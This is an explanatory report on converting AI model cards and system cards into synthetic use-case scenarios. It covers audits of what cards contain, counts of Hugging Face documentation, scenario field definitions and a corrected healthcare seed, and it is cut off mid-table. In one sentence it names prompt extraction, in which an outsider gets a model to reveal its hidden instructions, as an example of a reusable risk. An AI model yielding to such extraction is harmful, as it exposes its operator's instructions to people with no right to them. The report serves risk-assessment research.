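# Converting Model Cards into Synthetic Use-Case Scenarios: Method, Coverage and Validity

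## What model cards and use-case scenarios are

A model card is a short document in which an AI model's developers describe its purpose, performance and limitations. A use-case scenario is a structured record of one imagined use of an AI system. It covers who operates the system, whom it affects, what good should come of it and how it could go wrong. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to generate many possible uses and harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explicitly asked a language model to turn a model card into scenarios. How far to trust such scenarios depends a good deal on their purpose.

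### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format as a one- to two-page record released with a trained model. (They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, and most later work gives that year.) They pointed to the electronics industry, where components come with datasheets describing their performance under test conditions. Machine learning had no equivalent, and people tended to discover a model's errors by experiencing them, as Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, did when commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues mainly asked for test results broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, because a good average can hide poor performance on a particular group.

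One of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. It has the nine standard sections:

| Section | What belongs there | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Neural network, version 1, from Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users; uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, finding smiling pictures; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
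| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Results by gender and age; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for training, as far as developers can disclose it | Training portion of CelebA |
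| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and combination of groups | A much larger share of wrong "smiling" labels for older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, mitigations, fraught uses | Faces of public figures only; no new information about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

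Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to adapt the list, and they acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The format spread widely. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports 450,000 cards in a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, but only 14% of them mentioned risks.

### System cards

The companies behind the most capable models publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. A system is the model plus everything the developer puts around it, such as filters, tools and the product through which people reach it. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed system cards at Meta as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. For example, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers an image generator,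 lists changes to the image model, refusals by ChatGPT, which writes the image model's prompts, and classifiers that check incoming requests. A card for the image model alone would have left out the refusals and the classifiers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) likewise covers a "thinking mode" that brings live web search into image generation.

These documents have grown to book length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past page 210, and a review of the card for the earlier Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts that one at 319 pages. The 5.1 card covers seven areas:

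- catastrophic risks, under the company's own scaling policy
- cybersecurity
- responses to harmful requests
- safety when the model acts as an agent
- alignment, roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend
- the model's own welfare
- capabilities

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. A scenario about misuse in biology may therefore be much more realistic for one configuration than for the other, and its writer has to name the configuration.

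A system card is longer than a model card and holds far more test evidence, but this only partly helps in making scenarios. The contents list of the 5.1 card has no heading for intended uses (a separate usage policy covers the prohibited ones), and a general-purpose model has no short list of intended users to start from. Cards from different companies are also hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that labs often test different things, and that even on a shared benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

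### From three lines to a scenario

Take an invented model and three lines from its card:

- Intended use: ranks tenants' written repair requests by urgency, so that housing staff can read the most urgent first.
- Out of scope: deciding whether a repair goes ahead.
- Limitations: English training data only; accuracy on messages under ten words unknown.

A generator, meaning a language model together with its prompt and settings, might turn them into this scenario:

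| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability | Ranks repair requests by urgency |
| AI user | A repairs coordinator at a housing association, who opens requests in ranked order |
| AI subject | A tenant in his seventies who lives alone and writes little English |
| Context | A freezing week in January, with 300 requests waiting and enough staff for 80 a day |
| Expected benefit | Burst pipes and dead boilers reach an engineer the same day |
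| Potential harm | Carbon monoxide poisoning |
| Failure trajectory | The tenant writes "boiler bad, head hurts". The model handles such short messages poorly and ranks this one 240th. The coordinator trusts the order and gets to it on the third day, after the tenant has spent two nights near a leaking boiler. |

The seven fields come from Zhao and colleagues, whose prompt also includes an eighth, the reason the case is ethically sensitive. The AI user operates the system or acts on its output. The AI subject is the person the system affects, who may never use it. The tenant in this example sends a message without knowing that software ranks it.

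Little of this scenario comes from the card. The capability and the benefit come from the card's first line, and the failure is based on its third. The tenant, the cold week, the backlog and the leaking boiler are invented. These details make the scenario worth reading, but nobody has checked them.

### Hazard, harm, risk and incident

This report distinguishes between hazard, harm, risk and incident, terms that people use loosely. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In the boiler scenario, the hazard is a ranking whose accuracy on short messages is unknown, used in an office where staff take days to reach the bottom of the queue. Harm is the damage itself, here the tenant's poisoning. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. An incident is a recorded real event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. If a coordinator spotted a message like the one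 in the scenario just in time and reported it, that would be an incident. The boiler scenario contains a hazard and a harm but, strictly speaking, not a risk, because it gives no probability.

That gap matters when someone has to decide what to fix. Suppose the association receives 10,000 requests a year. If one request in 200 ends the way the scenario does, 50 people a year will be poisoned and the association should switch the tool off today. If the figure is one in two million, the association can expect one case in two centuries. The scenario would be worded the same in both cases. Counting repeated scenarios doesn't reveal the rate either, because a generator that returns the boiler story six times out of ten provides evidence only about the generator. In the ethical considerations section of the original card format, Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to identify who might suffer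 harm, how likely it is and how large, and to state what they could not determine.

Published work doesn't always distinguish the terms. Rao and colleagues give biases that a model picks up from its training data as an example of a model-specific "risk", though "hazard" would be more precise. Zhao and colleagues score their stories on "likelihood", and their best result from the main judge is a win rate of about 97%. This measures how often the judge, a language model, preferred their stories to a baseline's for realistic AI behaviour and meaningful consequences, not how probable any harm is.

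### Why people make the conversion

A model card describes a model, but harm depends on who uses the model, on whom and where. The smile detector wrongly labels older men as smiling more often than it does other people. In an app that picks out cheerful holiday photos, this error would put a photo of someone who isn't smiling in the album. If an employer used the same labels to score video interviews for warmth, the error would affect who gets a job. The card does rule out emotion detection, but its ethical considerations are two sentences about celebrities and public data that don't mention any harm or anyone affected.

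The same error can also matter differently to different people. Mitchell and colleagues observe that in surveillance, the people watching may care most about missed detections, and the people being watched about false alarms. Both groups can use the same error table, but anyone writing a scenario has to name a particular person.

Rao and colleagues distinguish risks that arise from a model's own capabilities and limitations from risks tied to a specific application, such as bias against attendees when a model transcribes an online meeting. They argue that risks from human interaction or at the scale of society begin to emerge only once someone specifies a use. They also cite the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, which prioritises evaluating systems in their context of use. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) takes up Meta's argument that risk sits at the boundary of the whole system,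 from data through model to product, and concludes that model cards alone are insufficient for organisations running AI in their business.

Scenarios are also useful in practice because even developers who know AI well struggle to envision uses and their risks. Cards may not reach the people with most at stake. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that those affected by a model would use its card to understand it and seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better. Affected people can dispute a scenario, such as a story about a tenant's boiler, more easily than a table of error rates.

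The main objection is that people may stop thinking about harms once a machine lists them. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection against earlier tools. They answer that in their own design, the language model only writes scenarios and stories, and people judge what counts as a harm. This seems only partly right, since their scenario format includes a field for potential harm, which the language model fills in.

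### Four purposes

People make scenarios for at least four purposes, and a set that is good for one can be useless for another.

A design team brainstorms to find harms it would otherwise have missed, so scenarios used for brainstorming should be judged by whether people who read them go on to name more kinds of harm than people who didn't. A far-fetched scenario wastes only a minute of somebody's time. Zhao and colleagues judge their method this way, and they state that a wider range of harms doesn't mean all of them are equally plausible.

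An impact assessment is a document that describes whom an organisation's system may affect and how, often because a law or standard requires one. Far-fetched scenarios do more damage here because they draw attention away from realistic ones, and omissions are even worse. The assessor needs to know which statements are supported by the model card or other evidence, which groups the scenarios leave out, and roughly how likely and how serious each harm is.

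Scenarios can also be starting points for tests. From the boiler story, a tester could send the ranker 500 urgent messages of under ten words and count how many end up in the bottom half of the queue. The test inputs have to resemble real messages and the expected answers have to be right, but it hardly matters whether the tenant is a believable character. The second sample card from Mitchell and colleagues, for a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, shows what synthetic tests can do. The test set consists of template sentences with identity terms swapped in. The first version of the classifier did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched what some users had found. The card includes the caveat that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

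A meeting of tenants and repairs staff needs a scenario that they recognise and can follow step by step. The evidence that it works has to come from them, because scores from a language model acting as judge can't show whether they understood how the failure happened, or whether the scenario raised concerns that the same meeting would have missed without it.

### Where the practice comes from

People were imagining how technologies could fail before there were software tools for it. In speculative design, they use what-if stories about future technologies to bring out assumptions and possible harms, without claiming to predict anything. Klassen and Fiesler brought this approach into computing education in 2022 with a writers' room modelled on the television series *Black Mirror*. From 2023 on, researchers used language models for part of this work. AHA! (2023) combined them with crowd workers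 to anticipate the harms of a planned system, Farsight (2024) helped people prototyping with language models to identify harms, and ExploreGen (2024) generated possible uses and assessed the regulatory risk of each. Rao and colleagues, who review these tools, object that none of them distinguishes one model from another, so an image generator trained on pornography would get the same warnings as one trained on safe pictures. Their own system, RiskRAG, retrieves risks from existing model cards and from 649 recorded incidents. Zhao and colleagues then built a healthcare pipeline that explicitly turns cards into scenarios. They collected 38 ideas for consumer health products from *Wired* articles, product descriptions and research papers, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a model specification for each, and generated ten scenarios per idea. The "model cards" were therefore machine-written too, and Zhao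 and colleagues caution that such scenarios are no substitute for analysing a deployed system.

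## Checking what the source card contains

A language model asked for seven fields will return seven, whatever the source card contains. Where the card has nothing relevant, the model makes up something plausible and writes it as confidently as the rest. These gaps are much easier to find by reading the card beforehand than by reading 300 finished scenarios.

### An audit to run before generating

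The audit sorts the scenario fields into those the card supports, those it supports in part and those it leaves to the generator. It takes five steps:

1. Note the model's version and configuration, and collect whatever else the developer has published about it. Usage policies are easy to miss. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, but neither their cards nor their licences refer to it, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.
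2. Delete any template text. If the model is an adapted version of another model, compare the two cards, since a copied passage may be true only of the original.
3. Split what remains into single statements.
4. Match the statements to the scenario fields, and mark each field as stated, partly stated or missing.
5. For each gap, look for another document, leave the field blank, or let the generator invent something and label it as invented.

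A language model can do most of the splitting and matching. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes MCTidy, a tool that sorts an existing card under the standard headings and writes "Not available" wherever it finds nothing. The tool was tested on 48 unusually good cards, all with at least 1,000 words of description and with a median of 69 statements per card. It lost a median of 4.5% of the statements and misplaced content in 1.9% of the sections. It also invented a little content, mostly in descriptive sections, so someone still has to compare the result with the original.

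For the repairs ranker and its three-line card, the audit would look like this:

| Scenario field | Where to look in a card | What the repairs card offers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model details, intended use | Stated: ranks requests by urgency |
| AI user | Intended users | Partly stated: "housing staff", no particular role |
| AI subject | Factors, ethical considerations | Partly stated: tenants, but not which ones |
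| Context | Intended use, factors | Missing: workload, staffing, time of year |
| Expected benefit | Intended use | Stated: staff read the most urgent requests first |
| Potential harm | Ethical considerations | Missing |
| Failure trajectory | Limitations, test results, caveats | Partly stated: English only, short messages untested |

Mistakes are easiest to make where the card only partly supports a detail in the scenario. In the boiler scenario, the model handles short messages poorly. The card lists its accuracy on such messages as unknown, so the generator has turned a missing test into a bad result. This hardly matters in a brainstorm, but in an impact assessment it would be a false statement about a product.

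You can find out what a generator assumes by running it several times with the full card and several times with only the model's name and task. If a detail such as an elderly tenant who lives alone appears in both sets of scenarios, it probably didn't come from the card.

### What cards on Hugging Face contain

The audit will be short for most public models because their cards contain so little. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, which is the 14% that the RiskRAG paper reports as mentioning risks. That figure greatly overstates how many cards describe risks, because 52,983 of those sections were still the default template's request for the developer to describe them, and some others only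 pointed to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had any risk information. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates (the untouched template must account for most of them), and only 2,672 cards had risk text of their own.

Rao and colleagues ran the same search on an older snapshot, the one behind *What's documented in AI?* by Liang and colleagues (2024):

| | Up to October 2022 | July 2024 |
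|---|---|---|
| Models | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 5,546 (17%) | 64,116 (14%) |
| Cards with actual risk information | 4,179 (13%) | 9,668 (2%) |
| Cards with risk text of their own | 322 (1.0%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |
| Average length of that text | 883 characters | 760 characters |

The paper gives the number of risk-related sections in 2022 as both 5,546 and 4,546, so the figure of 4,179 may be 1,000 too low. Either way, the share of cards with real risk information fell sharply in under two years, even though their number roughly doubled. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones and reuse their risk sections. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found something similar when they traced which models were adapted from which among 1.86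 million on Hugging Face. An adapted model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of adapted models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Developers seem to have some reason to write better cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads.

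Even genuine risk text is often too general for a scenario. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the individual risks, then looked for themes. They found that developers often repeated the same few worries about bias, output quality, harmful content and privacy in different words. Many entries were also vague, such as "makes mistakes" or "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". A generator can attach any failure to "makes mistakes", so an auditor should mark the field as missing.

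A few entries are much better. One developer warned of trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens", or roughly 100 English words. A writer can base a scenario on that warning, such as one where a tenant's long complaint mentions the smell of gas only in its last line and the model misses it. A tester can check for this failure in an afternoon. Cards will seldom support scenarios about deliberate misuse, which is common in recorded incidents but makes up only 4% of the risks developers report.

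### Newer counts

More models now have cards, but the cards are short. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. Cards for popular models are somewhat longer, but only 231 of the 926 English cards that Toma and colleagues collected from the most popular models had 1,000 words of description.

Two counts from 2026 seem to contradict each other on how often models have safety documentation. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) with the most downloads as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% had safety-related fields. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found documented technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk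 assessment for 10%.

The two studies used different samples and methods. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, which a one-line disclaimer can satisfy, and they themselves criticize phrases like "may generate harmful content" that come with no test or conditions. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used undercounts. It found no intended use or evaluation metrics for any of the 97,940 models, which can't be right, and they acknowledge that its way of extracting text may affect the results. I wouldn't trust either percentage as an estimate of how many cards can support a scenario.

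Smaller studies that looked at content are more useful here. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, mapped the documentation of 80 widely used language-model projects. Intended uses and overall benchmark scores were common. Misuse, out-of-scope uses, the conditions a model needs to work, and uncertainty appeared only sporadically. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face cards and found architecture and evaluation metrics in over 90%, but out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. Safety and bias sections were often superficial. They also counted 97 different headings for information about usage, so a keyword search will miss some of it.

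An auditor can therefore expect to find support for the capability and usually for the benefit, but much less for the harm or how it comes about. The developer's other cards are a good guide to what to expect, since Chae and colleagues found that documentation among the top 500 varied by developer and had almost no relation to downloads.

### General-purpose models and frontier system cards

The card for a general-purpose model can't list the model's uses, and such models make up most of the public repositories. Of the 97,940 models that Erfan and colleagues studied, 82,591 have text generation as their listed task.

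The long system cards from the leading companies don't solve this problem. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the generation of late 2025. They found the most extensive safety evaluations in OpenAI's document for GPT-5, including biological risk assessments and tests by several outside organisations. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 reported on the system as a whole in the most detail, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. These evaluations are useful for writing failure trajectories, since a finding that a model gives way under a certain kind of pressure can go straight into one, but they don't identify a user, a workplace or anyone affected.

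They also scored 50 models on how fully public sources document them, with three language models voting on each item. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80 points out of 100, and smaller providers between 40 and 65. However, intended use is worth only ten points, including three for out-of-scope uses, so a company could score 90 without naming a single use. The total scores also hide gaps in safety reporting. Reporting on hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, is worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 124 of the 200 available points. Many chatbot scenarios will centre on hallucinations, and their writers will often have no published test to cite.

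The writer needs a description of one deployment. Suppose the housing association has no specialised ranker and instructs a general-purpose model to sort the requests. The model's system card may run to 300 pages without mentioning tenants. The association knows how many requests come in, who reads them, how long the queue gets and whether anyone checks the bottom of it. A page of these facts, attached to the system card, would support more of the scenario than the card itself.

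Some companies already publish documents of this kind. *Blueprints of Trust* lists 22 system cards from Meta, each starting from a known product, for the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as those that rank feeds and search results. Usage policies also help, because a misuse scenario can start from a use the policy prohibits, but Chae and colleagues could find a policy through the card for only 21% of the top 500 models.

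If nobody has deployed the model yet, the generator has to invent the use as well as the rest of each scenario. The scenarios can then illustrate how someone might use the model, but they aren't evidence that anyone does.

### When no real card exists

Zhao and colleagues started from their 38 product ideas, such as estimating heart rate with a phone camera or tracking mental wellbeing from daily behaviour, rather than from existing cards. GPT-4o wrote a specification for each model, giving its name, its type of task, how it produces its output and what data it needs. These headings cover the technical part of a card but leave out test results and limitations, and GPT-4o had no tests to report.

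A scenario built on such a specification can't be evidence about how accurate any heart-rate app is, or which users it works poorly for. It also can't show what a developer knew, intended or disclosed, since no developer wrote the card. Checking the scenario against its card is nearly pointless too, because GPT-4o wrote both, and agreement between them shows only that GPT-4o is consistent.

A machine-written specification has something under every heading, but the typical real card is 238 words long and may have template text where the risks should be. Success with the 38 specifications therefore doesn't show that the method works on real cards.

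None of this undermines Zhao and colleagues' test of whether stories help people think of more kinds of harm. Readers can react to a story about an imaginary app as well as to one about a real app, provided they know which it is. Zhao and colleagues presented every story as hypothetical. Scenarios used outside the study need the same label, particularly if the idea came from a product description, because a reader who recognises the product could mistake an invented failure for a report of a real one.

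### Choosing a source card

The main reason to use a real card unaltered is that every supported field can be traced to a statement the developer can be held to. It is the right choice for questions about disclosure, such as whether a card gives a hospital enough information to foresee a certain failure. Adding material would spoil that test. The drawback is that many fields stay empty, and the generator needs an explicit instruction to leave them empty.

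An enriched card adds facts from other documents. The best-known tool for this is CardGen, designed to write a full card from a model's research paper and the README in its code repository (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*). For each of 31 questions, a language model breaks the question into smaller ones, picks the sections likely to hold the answer, and drafts an answer from its own knowledge. CardGen uses this draft only as a search query to find matching passages, and the language model then writes the final answer from those passages.

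Human raters compared the results with cards that Hugging Face staff had rewritten by hand:

| Quality | Human-written | CardGen with Claude 3 Opus | CardGen with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 4.51 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 4.99 |

The scores appear to be average ranks among eight candidates (each row adds up to 36), with eight the best. They show only which cards the raters placed ahead of others, so a card could rank high on accuracy and still contain errors. With the strongest model of the time, CardGen produced much fuller cards that ranked about the same as the human-written ones on accuracy. With a weaker model, its cards ranked well below the human-written ones on accuracy.

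Toma and colleagues directly checked for errors in 48 cards written by their second tool, MCGenie, which also draws on papers and repository files. They found 26 entirely correct. The others typically had one faulty section, either because a citation didn't match the content or because the language model had speculated. Agreement with the original cards was weaker in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, and failure trajectories depend heavily on those sections. CardGen has a similar weakness, because its question about risks tells the language model to act as a "practical ethicist" and asks for "known or foreseeable" issues, which encourages guessing. Anyone using an enriched card should keep the source beside each added statement and treat any unsourced risk as the generator's speculation.

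The supply of papers is another limit. Toma and colleagues found that papers improved the generated cards more than any other input, but only 13.5% of the models that Erfan and colleagues studied link to one. Rao and colleagues raised the same objection to CardGen in the RiskRAG paper, and added that it reproduces the existing format of risk sections along with its faults. Papers also describe models in the laboratory, so deployment documents are the better addition for information about the AI user, the AI subject and the context. The organisation running the system can usually write these documents even when the developer has published nothing.

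A machine-written card makes sense when there is no model yet. A team with only an idea can generate a card in a minute, then change the idea and try again before spending money on it. Such cards also suit teaching and experiments on the method, where a researcher may want 38 source cards with the same structure.

For an impact assessment or a test plan, I would start from the real card, add the deployment documents, and leave blank anything neither covers. The housing association's card has no accuracy figure for short messages, and someone has to run a test to get one because a generator can't supply it.

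## Choosing the fields of a scenario

The audit sorts a card's statements into scenario fields, so it works only if people agree on what belongs in each field. A small error can have a large effect. A worked example published by Zhao and colleagues lists the wrong person as the AI user, which changes who appears responsible for the harm.

### Seven fields and an eighth

Zhao and colleagues write a scenario as seven fields, S = (a, u, s, x, b, h, f). An eighth field, the ethical reason, appears only in their prompt. The definitions below are slightly stricter than theirs.

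| Field | What belongs there | What to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (a) | What the system does with its input, specific enough to test | What people hope to achieve with it |
| AI user (u) | The organisation that runs the system and the person who acts on its output | Anyone whom the system only scores, ranks or describes |
| AI subject (s) | The person or group the output affects, with the circumstances that matter to the failure | Details that could change without changing the outcome |
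| Context (x) | Where, when and how someone uses the system, and what goes into it | The failure itself |
| Expected benefit (b) | Who gains what when the system works | The capability in other words |
| Potential harm (h) | The damage someone suffers at the end | The model's error |
| Failure trajectory (f) | The events that lead from the input to the harm, in order | General warnings, such as "may be biased" |
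| Ethical reason | The right or value at stake | Factual claims that need evidence |

The biggest difference is in the failure trajectory. The prompt describes this field as "possible problematic uses of the AI system", which a generator could satisfy with "staff may rely on it too much". The worked example gives a sequence of events, which is far more useful because a reader can look for the point where somebody could have stepped in.

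The prompt also includes a question about who else is involved besides users and subjects, but it provides no field for the answer. In the boiler scenario, this might be a daughter who could prevent the harm by phoning the housing association on her father's behalf, or a neighbour who could be harmed because their flat shares the leaking flue. A writer can put the daughter in the context and list the neighbour as a second AI subject.

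### Where the fields come from

Capability, AI user and AI subject match three of the five concepts in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023). The five are domain, purpose, capability, user and subject. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis chose them from the draft EU AI Act as the facts someone needs to decide whether a system is among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In their example, a law enforcement authority (user) applies behaviour analysis (capability) to people suspected of a crime (subjects) to assess their past criminal behaviour (purpose). The domain is law enforcement, and the system is very likely to be high-risk.

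*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used the same five concepts to generate uses of facial recognition. In one example, a school tracks attendance by matching students' faces with a database. The school could use the same capability to record which students spend their breaks together, but most parents would see that use very differently. Purpose and capability therefore need separate entries.

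The seven fields used by Zhao and colleagues include neither domain nor purpose. They didn't need a domain field because all their scenarios were about consumer health. Leaving out purpose is a bigger loss, because it tends to end up in the capability field. Scenarios based on a general-purpose model's card should include both. Golpayegani and colleagues advise reassessing whether a system is high-risk whenever any of their five concepts changes, and it makes sense to treat such a change as a new scenario too. They also published an open vocabulary that includes 114 purposes and 30 capabilities. Choosing entries from such a list makes scenarios easier to count than writing them in free text.

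Earlier papers define the "AI user" in slightly different ways. Golpayegani and colleagues define it as the entity under whose authority the system operates, which they distinguish from an end user. For Herdel and colleagues, it is the individual or organisation in charge of deploying and managing the system. The examples in the prompt from Zhao and colleagues are doctors, hospital staff and caregivers, who mostly work for whoever is in charge. The table above therefore has two entries, one for the organisation and one for the person.

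For the tuple itself, Zhao and colleagues cite a test of privacy. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, wanted to know whether language models leak private information when they write emails or posts for someone. Each test starts from a seed, a short structured record with five parts:

- the type of data
- the person it is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the transmission principle, meaning how or on what conditions the information passes

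For example, an assistant with access to John's calendar might email his manager and mention that John is talking to other companies about a job. Changing a single part of the scenario can change whether this is acceptable. If the information came from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended, sharing it would be fine.

This suggests testing any detail in a scenario by changing it and seeing whether the judgement changes. In the boiler scenario, making the tenant thirty years younger would hardly affect the story, but giving him fluent English might, because he would probably write a longer message.

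Some evidence suggests that people can judge such short records consistently. Three annotators rated each seed, and their agreement on whether it was privacy-sensitive was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they only had to decide whether sharing a piece of information broke a norm, and they removed unclear seeds as they went. Judging whether a medical scenario is plausible is harder, and seven filled fields may not be enough to do it.

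### Use case cards and Risk Cards

*Use case cards* (Hupont and Baldassarri, 2024) describes a card format that concentrates on how a system should be used. Each card has a table covering the system's intended purpose and a diagram of how people interact with it, drawn in UML, a standard notation in software engineering. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, points out that the diagram separates what AI does from what ordinary software does. For the repairs ranker, it would show that AI orders the queue while a plain script sends the tenant a receipt. That helps a scenario writer avoid blaming the model for a fault in the script.

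Eleven experts who knew the AI Act validated the use case card format, and the team prepared five cards for real products. This is decent support for the design, but little evidence of how well a busy product team would fill in a card. The format also includes little about failures. Hupont and Baldassarri list potential risks and ethical considerations among the table's sections, but in Golpayegani's comparison of documentation formats, use case cards don't meet the risk management criterion, which covers risks, impacts and control measures.

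*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes one Risk Card for each risk of language models, such as hate speech, so that people can reuse the card across models and applications. Two of the card's fields would improve almost any scenario.

One field pairs each affected party with a type of harm. The hate speech card lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the targeted group and legal harm to the publisher. A single potential-harm field would make it easy for a writer to stop after the first. The other field, "actions required for harm", records what else has to happen for harm to occur. For example, prompt extraction, in which an outsider gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions, causes harm only if that person obtains the text, recognises it as genuine and then acts on it.

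Derczynski and colleagues also want every card to include a credible citation or a clear example of how the harm arises, and they advise against writing a card when there is no clear evidence of harm. A machine-written scenario could pass as a clear example, so anyone combining the two formats should require the citation. Golpayegani criticises Risk Cards for leaving out measures to prevent or reduce the harm, and the seven scenario fields also omit them.

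### Correcting the MoodCapture seed

Zhao and colleagues include a complete seed for a system called MoodCapture. In the seed, a university teletherapy platform uses MoodCapture to score a student's risk of depression from live video before a call. The student hides suicidal thoughts behind a composed smile, and the system returns a low score. The therapist relies on the score, skips the suicide screening and offers only help with study skills. The student feels unseen, stops using the service and gets worse.

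The story is clear and fairly plausible, but several of the fields are wrong:

| Field | Published seed | Corrected seed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Triage for early detection of depressive symptoms during telehealth sessions | Scores depression risk from facial expressions on video |
| AI user | A high-achieving Southeast Asian student under academic pressure, hiding distress | A university counselling service, which runs the system, and a therapist, who reads the score |
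| AI subject | The same student, with no mention of ethnicity | A high-achieving Southeast Asian student who is used to hiding distress and has suicidal thoughts |
| Context | The platform scores live video before the call | As published, at a first appointment; the therapist sees the score before the student speaks |
| Expected benefit | Early identification, so that care can start sooner | The therapist notices depression that the student hasn't mentioned |
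| Potential harm | Distress goes undetected and nobody intervenes | The student's suicidal crisis worsens without treatment |
| Failure trajectory | One paragraph | Four separate links, set out below |
| Ethical reason | Such models may miss distress in people who suppress emotion because of stigma | Some students may get worse care because of their background |

The main error is that the student is listed as both AI user and AI subject. The therapist acts on the score, but appears in the seed only in the failure trajectory and becomes the AI user only in the simulation that follows. The student's ethnicity appears only in the AI user field, so replacing that entry with "therapist" and changing nothing else would delete a detail that the ethical reason depends on.

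This matters for responsibility because the law treats the two roles differently. The AI Act calls an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". The definition, which the *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) quotes, excludes personal, non-professional use. On a literal reading, the published seed therefore has no deployer. Only the provider, the company that developed the system and put it on the market, has duties, and the failure looks like the fault of a student who fooled an app by smiling. In the corrected seed, the counselling service chose to show its therapists the score, and one of them chose to skip the screening.

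The error also leads to the wrong safeguards. If the student is the user, the natural remedies are on-screen warnings and better instructions, which do little for someone hiding suicidal thoughts. Treating the service and the therapist as the users suggests better options. The service can require suicide screening at every first appointment and, before buying the system, ask for evidence that the model works on people who mask their distress. The student, as the subject, needs different safeguards, such as notice that the camera feeds a risk score and a way to refuse without losing the appointment.

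The user and the subject can be the same person. Gluroo, another system in the same study, estimates the carbohydrates in a meal from a photograph. An adult with diabetes who photographs lunch and uses the estimate to choose an insulin dose fills both roles, so the writer should deliberately name that person in both fields.

The capability field needs correcting because it determines which failures are believable. The published entry describes a goal rather than a capability, and it places the analysis during the session, although the context field places it before the call. In their user study, Zhao and colleagues say that MoodCapture infers heart rate, blood pressure and stress from facial video. A composed smile could easily mislead a system that reads expressions, but would much less obviously mislead one that measures a pulse.

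The published ethical reason is a factual claim about how accurate the model is for certain people, so it belongs with the model's output in the failure trajectory, along with any evidence for it.

### Writing the failure as separate links

The published potential harm, that distress goes undetected and nobody intervenes, combines a model's error with a therapist's failure to act, so a reader can't tell which to fix. Most failures are easier to work with when split into four linked parts: an input, an output, a human decision and a consequence. Each part should describe one event that an observer could see or look up in a record.

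| Link | In the MoodCapture case | How to test it | How to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The camera records a composed face, although the student has suicidal thoughts | Compare volunteers' videos with what they tell a clinician the same day | Add a written questionnaire, so that the score doesn't depend on the face alone |
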